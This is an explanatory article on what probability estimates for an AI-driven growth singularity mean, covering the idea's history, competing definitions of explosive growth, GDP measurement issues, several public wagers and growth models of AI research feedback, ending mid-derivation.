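# Probability Estimates for a Technological Singularity: Defining, Eliciting and Betting on Explosive Growth

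## What a growth singularity is and what a percentage for it means

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), begins to advance so fast that past experience no longer helps anyone predict what comes next. A growth singularity is the economic version, a point after which output grows far faster than it ever has. Economists who want a measurable term usually speak of explosive growth, meaning growth at about ten or more times the recent rate. Some forecasters expect AI to cause this within a decade or two, others think it very unlikely, and both groups now state their views as percentages. To interpret such a percentage, one needs to know which event it refers to and what a probability can mean for an event that has never happened.

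### Where the idea came from

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. He presented the full argument ten years later at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would soon create minds of greater than human intelligence through AI programs, computer networks, close links between humans and machines, or biology. He reasoned that progress would speed up once such minds drove it, and that this progress would include creating even more intelligent minds at ever shorter intervals.

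Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. That window, which has four years left, resembles the ranges that forecasters give today, but it has no probability attached. We can't tell from "surprised" whether Vinge allowed a 2% or a 20% chance of a date outside it.

Vinge took the word "singularity" second-hand from the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam's account of the conversation is a single sentence that gives no date or growth rate and does not mention thinking machines. He did not record which of the two men used the word. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary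 progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

The mechanism came from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine how it was built and then asking it to design a larger and more economical one, which would set off an "explosive development in science". Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In the passage that Vinge quotes, Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. This forecast is more definite than Vinge's because it gives a probability above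 50% and a deadline.

The idea of a growth singularity does not depend on machines. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and expected technological progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two millennia of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 (*The Singularity Has a Distribution*, 2026). That date has passed, and the population had stopped following the curve decades earlier, when birth rates fell.

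Economists came to the subject late. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, stated the hypothesis that computing and AI will improve until they cross some boundary, after which economic growth will accelerate sharply. Growth statistics can provide evidence for or against this version of the hypothesis.

### Three events under one name

Fisher and Severini mention a count of nine overlapping theories of the singularity. For growth forecasts, it is enough to distinguish between infinite output, explosive growth and an intelligence explosion.

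Infinite output is a mathematical notion. An economy that grows by a steady 2% a year will eventually pass any given level, but its output is finite on every date. Output reaches infinity by a finite date only if the growth rate rises fast enough as the economy gets larger. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to the economy's size, so that it is 2% a year now, 4% when output has doubled, and 8% when it has doubled again. With today's output set at 1, output *Y* then follows the equation d*Y*/d*t* = 0.02*Y*², whose solution is *Y* = 1/(1 − 0.02*t*), with *t* in years. The first doubling takes 25 years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. These intervals never add up to more than 50 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 50. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this a Type II growth explosion. In their Type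 I explosion, the growth rate also rises without limit, but output stays finite on every date.

Nobody seems to expect the infinity itself. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field does, and treats the date in such a model as a sign that some force missing from the equations must take over before then. Ord also shows that growth can outrun every exponential and still never reach infinity, for instance when a quantity *A* grows at the rate *A* log *A*. An essay from the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, objects to the word "singularity" for just this reason. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* proposes to measure the event by the growth rate of the world economy instead. (The essay goes too far in adding that feedback loops only ever produce exponentials. The economy in the example above is a feedback loop, and it does not.)

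Most of the published percentages are about explosive growth, which has to be defined by a threshold. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the terms of a public wager from August 2026, sets it at 15% in a single year for US output per person. An earlier bet, which the economist Bryan Caplan describes in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, depends partly on whether world output rises 30% above its previous yearly peak by 2043. Explosive growth usually means ten times the normal rate, which would be 20% for the US, where 2% is normal, and close to 30% for the world, where the rate is nearly 3%. The American bet's threshold is therefore somewhat lower than the usual one.

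An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace. It is measured by the ability of machines, not by economic output.

Explosive growth does not require infinite output, since growth of 30% a year for twenty years would multiply output by 190 and leave it finite. A curve on its way to infinity must pass every growth threshold before it gets there, but it can look ordinary for a long time. In the example above, the growth rate is still only 4% after 25 years and does not reach 15% until year 43. A forecaster could be certain that the economy was on that path and still give almost no chance to 15% growth by 2033.

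Neither kind of growth needs an intelligence explosion. In one case that Aghion and colleagues analyze, machines take over every task in the production of goods, and ordinary technical progress is then enough to raise the growth rate without limit, even though no AI is redesigning itself. In another, output grows toward infinity while people still do part of the work.

An intelligence explosion could also leave economic growth roughly unchanged, so thinking one likely does not commit someone to a particular view about growth. Aghion and colleagues divide work into cognitive and physical tasks and suppose that machines become infinitely good at the cognitive ones. If production still requires the physical tasks, output depends on how fast those improve, which physical laws may limit. They point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War while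 economic growth has not accelerated. Nordhaus makes a similar point, that consumers may love their iPhones but cannot eat what the phones produce. Aghion and colleagues also model the counter-argument, that a superhuman intelligence would find ways to speed up physical work too. According to a late 2026 post on the economics blog Noahpinion, it is unclear what an intelligence explosion would mean for the economy, because past technologies have tended to raise productivity quickly wherever they became worth adopting and then stop raising it. The post adds that AI could become superhuman in most fields at its present steady pace, without an explosion.

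### Growth rates, doubling times and the historical record

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and gross world product is the equivalent for the whole planet. Real GDP is adjusted for changes in prices, so if spending on output rises by 5% and prices rise by 3%, real GDP has grown by about 2%. Dividing real GDP by the population gives output per person, which is a better guide to living standards. Total output grows roughly at the rate of output per person plus the rate of population growth. If output per person grows by 2% a year and the population by 1%, total output grows by about 3%. A forecast of "15% growth" should therefore specify whether the figure is for total output or output per person.

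Because growth compounds, the difference between 2% and 15% yearly growth is larger than it looks. Output growing at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold | Output after 10 years (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 116 | 1.2 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 16 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 13 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 8.8 | 13.8 |

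If output per person grows 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years. At 30% a year, it doubles in less than three years and is nearly fourteen times as high after ten.

The 2% in the top row is the historical US growth rate, which Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts at roughly 2% a year over 150 years. A chart in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) shows income per person following a 2% trend line since 1870, through the Great Depression and after it. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the trend. This could be evidence that AI will not change it either, but growth might have slowed without those inventions, in which case the steady trend is weaker evidence about what a larger invention could do.

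Growth in single years has sometimes been far from the trend. US output grew by more than 15% in each year from 1941 to 1943, as war production put idle workers and factories to use. Poorer countries can grow fast for decades because they can adopt machines and methods that already exist elsewhere. Japan grew by around 10% a year in the 1960s, and China by about the same for three decades from 1980, but both slowed as they caught up. Sustained growth of 15% in the United States would be faster than China's growth in its best decades, even though the United States has no more advanced country to copy.

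Over a longer span growth has not been steady at all. The Industrial Revolution, according to Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, raised global growth from near zero to something over 2% a year. An article from *The Economist*, *Eureka all day long*, gives the stages: 0.5% a year between 1700 and 1820, which was already five times the earlier rate, then 1.9% by the end of the nineteenth century and an average of 2.8% in the twentieth. The economist Robin Hanson looked further back and found two great jumps. In the figures that the Foresight Institute essay reports, the growth rate of world output rose about 250-fold with farming and about 60-fold with industry. Hanson suggested that another jump of that kind would have the world economy doubling every week to a month. (Dividing the present doubling time of 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives something slower, between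 three months and three weeks, though still far beyond any threshold in the table.)

Two jumps are a small sample to extrapolate from, and growth has slowed in recent decades. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that uses estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, lists how long each successive doubling of world output took: 1,000 years for the one that ended in the year 1000, then about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that took longer. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether a forecaster should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent stagnation. Much of the disagreement about growth singularities is over how to weigh this history, apart from any question about AI.

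### What the percentage means

A percentage for a growth singularity can only express a degree of belief, because there are no similar past cases to look back at, as there are when a weather forecaster gives rain a 20% chance. One way to make this concrete is to imagine a ticket that pays $100 if the singularity happens and nothing otherwise. Ignoring the wait for the money, a person whose probability is 20% would think $20 a fair price to buy or sell the ticket.

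I. J. Good was a Bayesian statistician, so he treated probabilities as beliefs to revise when evidence comes in. Gizmodo reports that he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from new data. No amount of evidence can move a probability of exactly zero. Someone who thinks explosive growth is absurd should therefore still give it a small probability, such as 1% or 0.01%, if they want to be able to recognize it from the evidence.

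Degrees of belief are personal, but each person's must be consistent. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to a year of 15% US growth by 2033 must give at least 10% to the same event by 2040, and at most 10% to a year of 30% growth by 2033.

Bettors state the same beliefs as odds. At odds of 4:1 against an event, its backer stakes $1 to win $4. The backer would break even by winning one such bet in five, since the $4 win would cover the four $1 losses, so the odds imply a probability of 20%. (Reading 4:1 as one in four, or 25%, is a common mistake.) In general, odds of *n*:1 against correspond to a probability of 1/(*n* + 1), so 9:1 is 10% and 99:1 is 1%. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* uses 4:1 odds, with $60,000 staked on fast growth against $240,000, and gives the implied probability as 20%. The bet makes financial sense for a backer who thinks fast growth is more than 20% likely and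 an opponent who thinks it is less likely than that.

Many published figures are conditional, meaning they give the probability of the event if something else happens first. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, for example, reports both economists' unconditional growth forecasts and their forecasts if AI progresses rapidly. The two can differ greatly. A forecaster might see a 25% chance of rapid AI progress, a 40% chance of explosive growth if it comes, and a 1% chance if it does not. The unconditional probability is then 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.01, or just under 11%, so a newspaper could correctly quote this person at either 40% or 11%. A colleague who accepts the 40% and the 1% but thinks rapid progress is 80% likely would arrive at 32%, even though the two agree on how AI progress would affect growth.

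A scenario can describe a path for growth without giving its probability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes one in which world growth stays at about 2% until the end of 2026, then rises to 15% in 2027 and then to 30% a year. It follows an essay by the AI commentator Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that such rates "could" come by the end of the decade. The scenario is useful for working out consequences, but "could" is compatible with a probability of 2% or of 70%.

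### Who makes the estimates

Four groups supply most of the estimates. Growth economists reason from models and the historical record, and they know what has held economies back before. AI researchers are the first to see what AI systems can do, though few have studied how a new technology spreads through an economy. Superforecasters have proved unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that came due within months or a few years. Bettors stake their own money on a view and can have any background. In the August 2026 wager, the philosopher William MacAskill is betting on fast growth and the economist Benjamin Moll is betting against it.

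Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society rest less on technical knowledge than on assumptions about history and long-run technological change, and that the notion of expertise should be widened to reflect this. That seems right for growth, since someone who knows all about what AI will be able to do can still be badly wrong about the other half of the problem.

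## Defining the event so that a bet on it can be settled

Two people who want to bet on a growth singularity must first agree on whose output to measure, whether to divide it by population, how fast it must grow and for how long, and by what date. They also need a source for the figures and someone to settle disputes. Anyone who estimates the probability of explosive growth makes the same choices, often without stating them. Recent public bets contain some of the most careful definitions of the event, because bettors have money at stake and so look harder for gaps in the wording.

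### Variable, threshold, duration and deadline

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it grew by 15% in a year while every other country grew by 3%, the world economy would grow by only 6%, so a bet on US growth could pay out while world growth was still far below the threshold for a bet on it. Measuring output per person instead of total output usually makes less difference, because the US population tends to grow by less than 1% a year.

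Bettors generally want a threshold that no ordinary event could reach. A reader commenting on a post by the writer Freddie deBoer gives the fastest single year of US growth as 18.9%, in 1942, and the fastest five-year average as 13.3% a year, for the period ending in 1943. The population grew by about 1% in 1942, so output per person rose by more than 17%. Another mobilization on that scale would win the August 2026 bet for the fast-growth side without AI, because the threshold is 15% and the cause of the growth does not matter. In a bet with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the same reader had set the threshold at 20% a year, one and a half times the five-year record.

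A five-year average reduces the effect of unusual years, but it is slow to reflect a real change. Three years of 3% growth followed by two years of 30% average 13% a year, so an economy could be two years into explosive growth and still count as normal under such a rule.

Published definitions differ on all these points. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product (GWP), occurring by 2100. *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk between the researchers Tamay Besiroglu and Matt Clancy, describes growth of 20% a year for ten years, equivalent to about 90 years of progress at the usual 2%. The bet in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* depends on the total change in world output rather than a yearly rate. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell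 and the foundation Open Philanthropy, wins if output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, by the end of 2044.

Suppose the world's population stays constant while its economy grows by 3% a year until 2034, 22% a year from 2035 to 2044, and 3% a year after that. Suppose the United States follows the same path. Output in 2044 would be nearly ten times its 2024 level.

| Definition | What has to happen | On this path |
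|---|---|---|
| Asterisk | 20% growth a year for ten years | Yes, by 2044 |
| Caplan–Karnofsky | World output four times its 2024 level by the end of 2044 | Yes, in 2040 |
| Davidson | World growth above 30% in a year by 2100 | No |
| Caplan–Barnett | World output more than 30% above its earlier peak by 1 January 2043 | No |
| Moll–MacAskill | US output per person at least 15% above its earlier peak by the end of 2033 | No, the growth comes too late |

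Someone certain that the economy would follow this path could give explosive growth a probability of 100% or 0%, depending on the definition.

The results can also be reversed. Suppose growth is 31% in 2040 and 3% in every other year from 2025 to 2044. That single year satisfies Davidson's definition and wins Barnett his bet against Caplan, but Karnofsky loses because output in 2044 is only 2.3 times its 2024 level. Karnofsky would win if the world economy grew by 7.2% a year for twenty years, though hardly anyone would call that a singularity. It would be astonishing for the whole world, but China grew faster for three decades.

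### What the official figures can leave out

All these definitions rely on real output, which statisticians calculate by separating changes in price from changes in quantity. This is difficult when products improve. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) explains the usual remedy, hedonic adjustment, in which statisticians treat a computer or a car as a set of characteristics and compare prices with those characteristics held constant. If this year's $1,000 laptop is twice as good as last year's, its price has in effect halved, and a shop that sells the same number of laptops has doubled its real output.

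Statisticians then have to add up goods whose output grows at different rates. Real GDP growth is roughly the average of these rates, each weighted by the good's share of spending, so producing 1% more of a good that makes up 20% of spending adds 0.2% to real GDP. When a good's price collapses, its share can change greatly within a year, and measured growth then depends on whether statisticians use the share from the start of the year or the end.

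Suppose an economy spends $99 on ordinary goods and $1 on AI services. A year later, the prices and quantities of ordinary goods are unchanged, but people use 20 times as many AI services at a tenth of the price, and so spend $2 on them. At the first year's prices, output has risen from $100 to $119, which is growth of 19%. At the second year's prices, it has risen from $99.10 to $101, which is growth of 1.9%. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) takes a geometric mean of the two calculations, which gives 10%. If its statisticians missed the fall in price altogether, they would report 1%. The winner of a bet with a threshold of 15% would depend on the formula.

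The BEA adopted its present method, chain-weighting, partly because of computers. The old method valued every year's output at the prices of one base year. A reader's reply to johnswentworth in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* quotes the agency's 1995 explanation that growth figures had become highly sensitive to the choice of base year and that the "spectacular fall in computer prices" had made the problem urgent. Chain-weighting in effect uses every year as a base year. But johnswentworth argues that a good whose price collapses soon carries almost no weight in the average, so real GDP growth mostly reflects goods that technology has not revolutionized.

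*Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), by the economist Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada, examines how much AI the official figures currently leave out. Korinek and McKelvey treated all US AI activity as if it took place on a separate island that imports electricity and labor, exports AI services and invests in new models. The island's GDP grew from about $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025, or roughly 145% a year in nominal terms. They estimated that the price of AI output of a given quality fell by 94% a year, whereas a fall of 20–30% counts as extreme in the official figures for fast-moving technologies. In real terms, then, AI GDP grew by about 2,600% a year.

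Almost none of this appears in US GDP, because GDP counts only final products and most AI output is an input to another firm's product. The price of AI also falls almost as fast as the quantity rises, so spending grows much more slowly than output. As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains had passed directly into final output, US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They infer quality from benchmark scores, which may be a poor guide to usefulness, so the true correction is probably smaller. Even adding the full 4 points to ordinary growth of 2–3% would leave 2025 growth at less than half the 15% threshold.

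GDP figures could understate growth even more, or they could suddenly catch up. Korinek and McKelvey expect that once AI can replace workers rather than just assist them, buyers will compare its price with a human wage instead of the price of last year's model. The price might then fall more slowly, and growth in AI output would show up in GDP more directly, perhaps abruptly.

Philip Trammell, an economist who studies AI and growth, thinks better price indexes cannot fix the deeper problem. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), he imagines an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows by 1% a year. People soon have plenty of food and spend a growing share of their money on music, so real GDP growth falls from 5% toward 1%, even though nobody has lost any food and everybody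 has gained music.

In Trammell's most extreme example, every good has its own singularity, a date by which it becomes free and unlimited. By then its share of spending is zero, because buyers have moved on to newer goods that are still scarce. The growth rate of real GDP never changes. An AI that invented new products fast enough could produce a mild version of this. Trammell does not recommend returning to fixed prices. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output measured at the old price of juice would be enormous, even though people would only have gained a lot of free juice.

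Trammell also shows that real GDP depends on the order in which things happen. If the string quartets disappear again, the economy produces only food, and as much of it as it would have anyway, yet its real GDP is lower than if nobody had ever invented quartets. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research organization, Trammell describes two versions of the United States that are identical in 1950 and in 2025, but in one of them the iPhone arrives in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Measured growth over the 75 years could differ between them, even with perfect data. It would be certain to match only if everyone had identical, unchanging tastes and divided their spending in the same proportions whether rich or poor. The problem builds up over time, so it matters more for a contract that compares 2044 with 2024 than for one that compares a quarter with the previous year.

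GDP could also miss explosive growth if AI systems produce things that no human buys. Reviewing a draft of Davidson's report in *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek asked "growth in what?" and pointed out that GDP is defined from an explicitly human point of view. It includes what people consume and the capital goods that will produce more for them later, while the energy and maintenance that an AI system uses count as intermediate goods. Korinek described two islands that trade with each other, one of humans who sell oil and one of AIs whose technology doubles every year. The humans buy some marvelous services from the AIs, but these are a small part of their consumption, and the price of their oil rises. Human GDP can rise modestly while AI GDP nearly doubles each year, indefinitely. Korinek called an AI take-off alongside a relatively stagnant human economy one of his central scenarios.

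The gap may be narrower than the islands suggest. New data centers and robot factories are capital goods, so building them counts toward GDP as long as human firms own them. A growth explosion that began with a building boom would appear in the official figures, at least until the machines were building for their own purposes.

Finally, a bet on fast growth settles the same way whether AI wrecks the economy or has little effect on it, and if the damage is bad enough there will be no growth figures and no bettors. In 2017 Caplan bet the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that the world would not end by 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky at the start, since Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended. Ted Sanders, commenting on the Econlib post (2017), noted that such a bet is also a bet on whether the parties or their estates will remember to settle it.

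### The August 2026 bet

The contract in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* settles several of these problems in advance. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above its previous peak, defined as the highest figure for any quarter up to one year earlier. The data come from the BEA's quarterly, seasonally adjusted series.

Measuring growth from the previous peak prevents a recovery from counting as explosive growth. If output per person falls from 100 to 85 in a recession and climbs back to 102 within a year, it has grown by 20% in that year but is only 2% above its earlier peak. The clause protects the side betting on slow growth, and the contract's record of the negotiation links it to a post by Moll.

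Another clause, which the record links to a post by MacAskill, protects the side betting on fast growth by requiring the population figure to count only human beings, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. Otherwise, adding a billion AI systems to the population could make measured output per person fall even if output per human had risen enormously.

The BEA publishes three estimates for each quarter over about three months and revises its figures for years afterwards. The bettors agreed that the fast-growth side wins as soon as any BEA release shows a qualifying quarter, even if later revisions lower the figure. If a release puts growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, they wait for the third estimate. These rules slightly favor fast growth, because one release above 15.5% is enough to win, whereas the other side wins only if no release shows a qualifying quarter through early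 2034, when the BEA first publishes a figure for the last quarter of 2033.

If the BEA abandons the series, or the parties disagree about the result, a neutral arbiter decides. The contract does not name one, which is a weakness because the parties would have to agree on an arbiter while already disputing the outcome.

The $60,000 and $240,000 are the totals of three separate bets. MacAskill stakes $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each stake $25,000, and Andrew Ho stakes $100,000 against each of them, so he carries most of the risk on the slow-growth side. The amounts rise with consumer prices from August 2026. If MacAskill wins, the money goes to a charity that works on AI safety or related risks. Nobody has put money in escrow, so payment depends on the bettors' honor and reputation. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a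 post on an economics blog, judged that neither side was bluffing and sided with Moll.

### Barnett against Sanders and Caplan

In 2023 the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett made two bets on world output, and Bet On It reproduces their terms. Barnett wins both if, by 1 January 2043, real gross world product in any single year exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. This threshold is easy to misread. It requires growth of more than 30%, but Caplan, explaining his skepticism in the same post, asks how world output is supposed to "more than double in a year", which would require growth of more than 100%.

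In the bet with Ted Sanders, Barnett can also win if world primary energy consumption passes 130% of its earlier peak. This measure doesn't depend on price indexes and includes the energy that machines use for their own purposes, so it partly addresses Korinek's concern. Trammell also suggests energy use as an index of how fast civilization is using up the resources within its reach. However, the energy condition may add little to Barnett's chances. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimate for *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) was January 2055, while the median for a related question about energy consumption was August 2073.

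Sanders staked $4,000 worth of shares in the US stock market against $1,000 worth from Barnett, at prices of 1 July 2023. That day was a Saturday, so they will have to use the price from another day. Caplan staked $2,000 worth of shares against Barnett's $500 worth, at prices of 27 July. They used shares because $2,000 in cash will be a trivial sum by 2043 if Barnett turns out to be right. Their bet covers only output, and it lapses if either man dies.

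The clause on world output does not name a data source. *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, shows how Barnett would choose one. The question can be settled with figures from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the United Nations or another highly credible institution, though Barnett reserves the right to exclude sources he considers unreliable. The Fund's headline figure for world growth weights countries by what their incomes can buy locally, which gives China and India more influence, while the World Bank's uses market exchange rates, which gives the United States more. If growth exploded in one country first, the institutions could therefore report quite different rates for the world.

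People can agree on the event and still disagree about its probability. Traders on that Manifold question put it at 45%. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) gave Caplan an 85% chance of winning, which implies a 15% chance of almost exactly the same event.

### Caplan against Karnofsky

Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad, so he wins if output either quadruples or halves. After a catastrophe, he could collect only if someone were still able to pay. According to the terms Caplan published, Karnofsky believes that his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period in history.

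The method of settlement is unusual. Karnofsky wins if there is at least one year for which Caplan finds it "plausible" that output crossed one of the limits "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Caplan promises to count "weird" production that official statistics might leave out, such as goods that autonomous AI systems make in outer space and that no human buys or sells. Karnofsky had in mind AI systems that produce huge amounts for mysterious reasons of their own, without enriching or attacking people. A reader of Caplan's post raised another case, in which official figures count the new goods but AI has made them so cheap that measured GDP has not risen. The word "conceptually" seems to let Caplan correct for that as well, though the terms don't require him to.

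Karnofsky stands to win $5,000 and Caplan $1,000, both adjusted for consumer prices. The loser must pay and publicly concede within three months of an unambiguous result. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated first, no money will change hands, but one of three backup judges, all of whom Caplan chose, will still name an official winner.

### deBoer's seventeen conditions

In February 2026 deBoer, who doubts that AI will transform the economy soon, offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. In a passage quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*, deBoer says he chose economic indicators because "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "the Singularity" have no scientific definition, so people can keep changing what counts as either one.

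Alexander did not accept those terms. He replied that his median date for AGI is in the early 2030s and that its full economic effects might take a few more years (Precariat Musings, *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, 2026). He was willing to make the same bet for 2036. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer on 18 February, called the bet unsettled, and the two men do not appear to have agreed on either date.

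The terms of deBoer's offer are still instructive. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists his 17 conditions, all of which must hold for him to win. Most are very loose. Unemployment may go as high as 18%, and the stock market may lose 60% of its value or more than triple. Real GDP may end up between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, which would allow growth of 10% a year for three years. Another condition caps labor productivity growth at 20% over the three years, or about 6% a year. An output boom would probably break that limit well before the one on GDP.

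A long list of conditions can be unlikely to hold in full even if each condition is likely to hold. If 17 independent conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9^17, or about 17%. In Manifold's companion market, *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, traders priced each condition separately, at between 71% and 92%. Multiplying those 17 prices gives 8%, yet traders put the chance that the whole list would hold at 60%, and at 61% in a later snapshot of the Manifold page.

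The main reason for the difference is correlation. An upheaval that pushed unemployment past 18% would probably also break the conditions on employment in business services, household income and wages, so failures would cluster in a few futures and most futures would have none. If all 17 conditions could fail only together, a 90% chance of each holding would mean a 90% chance of all of them holding. The separate prices may also be too low. Traders have little reason to push a play-money price from 89% to 99% on a question that stays open for three years, and one trader thought hardly any conditions had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing.

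The exception, in that trader's view, was the condition that no single occupational category of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) may lose half its jobs. It had the lowest price, 71%, and the full list cannot be more likely to hold than its least likely condition. Taken at face value, the prices mean that deBoer loses in 40 cases out of 100. This condition fails in 29 of those cases, and the other 16 conditions account for the remaining 11.

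Its meaning is also unclear. The BLS sorts jobs into 23 major groups and more than 800 detailed occupations, and traders argued over which of these deBoer meant by "category". If each of 800 occupations independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing half its jobs, there would be a 55% chance of this happening to at least one. One trader mentioned interpreters and translators, who could lose half their jobs in an otherwise ordinary economy. A reader of deBoer's post proposed counting only categories with at least a million jobs. Kling, an economist, thought the clause was rash. He gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, but expected many or all of the limits to be broken within six or eight years.

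In a comment on Kling's post, deBoer responded to the complaint that his limits were too generous by saying that unemployment had reached 15% in the pandemic for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had found it hard to choose limits that only AI could break. Each extra condition adds another way for the bet to be decided by a disaster unrelated to AI. Barnett's bet with Sanders has the same structure in reverse, since Barnett needs only one of two conditions to be met, and an energy boom without AI would be enough for him to win.

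### Official data or a trusted judge

The Moll–MacAskill contract is settled by a published number, while the Caplan–Karnofsky contract is settled by one man's opinion. Outsiders can check a published number, and the bettors cannot easily influence it. However, MacAskill could be right about AI and still lose. If machines transformed daily life by 2033 mainly through cheap new services, measured growth might reach only 10% and the skeptics would win. The odds therefore imply a 20% probability that measured growth will pass the contract's threshold, and a person who accepts that figure could consistently assign a higher probability to an economic transformation.

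Caplan can correct for such distortions, but he is also a party to the bet and has publicly doubted that AI will do anything dramatic soon. The money is probably too small to sway him. The greater danger is that he will sincerely see less change than Karnofsky does, because the two disagree about this kind of question. The word "plausible" partly offsets this, since Caplan need not be convinced that output quadrupled. An outsider forecasting the result must still predict Caplan's judgment as well as output. If output has a 25% chance of crossing one of the limits, and Caplan would recognize a crossing 80% of the time, Karnofsky has a 20% chance of winning, assuming Caplan never concedes by mistake.

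Official data seem the better choice for a bet that ends in 2033. The largest distortion Korinek and McKelvey found for 2025 was 4 percentage points, which would matter if growth were 12% but not if it were 3% or 30%. The case for a judge is stronger for a twenty-year bet, because errors in the index accumulate and much of the output might come from machines that no statistical agency covers. The bettors should choose a judge with no stake in the result, and should do so at the start, when neither knows which way a ruling would go.

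## Deriving a probability from models of economic growth

Growth models show how output would grow under certain assumptions. To get a probability of explosive growth from them, a forecaster has to judge how likely those assumptions are. Most of the disagreement is about whether research by machines would keep speeding up further research, and how much the tasks that machines cannot do would hold back everything else.

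### The feedback loop

Let *A* be the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make an economy or a technology, and let *R* be research effort, such as the number of researchers. In a model that goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995, ideas accumulate at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^φ · *R*^λ

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If it is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as many, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

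The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect later ones. If φ is 1, doubling the stock of ideas makes each researcher twice as productive, and a team of fixed size keeps *A* growing by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0, old ideas neither help nor hinder, so the team adds the same amount each year, a shrinking percentage of the total. A negative φ means that researchers have already made the easy discoveries and each new one takes more work than the last.

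Most estimates put φ well below 1. Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress has continued because the number of researchers has kept rising. If research effort, *R*, grows at a steady rate *n*, the growth rate of ideas, *A*, settles at λ*n*/(1 − φ), so *A* cannot grow quickly for long unless *R* does too.

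AI could remove this limit, because anyone with enough chips can copy software that does research. Ord describes a case in which AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and *A* is the efficiency of the software. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. *R* is then proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^(λ + φ)

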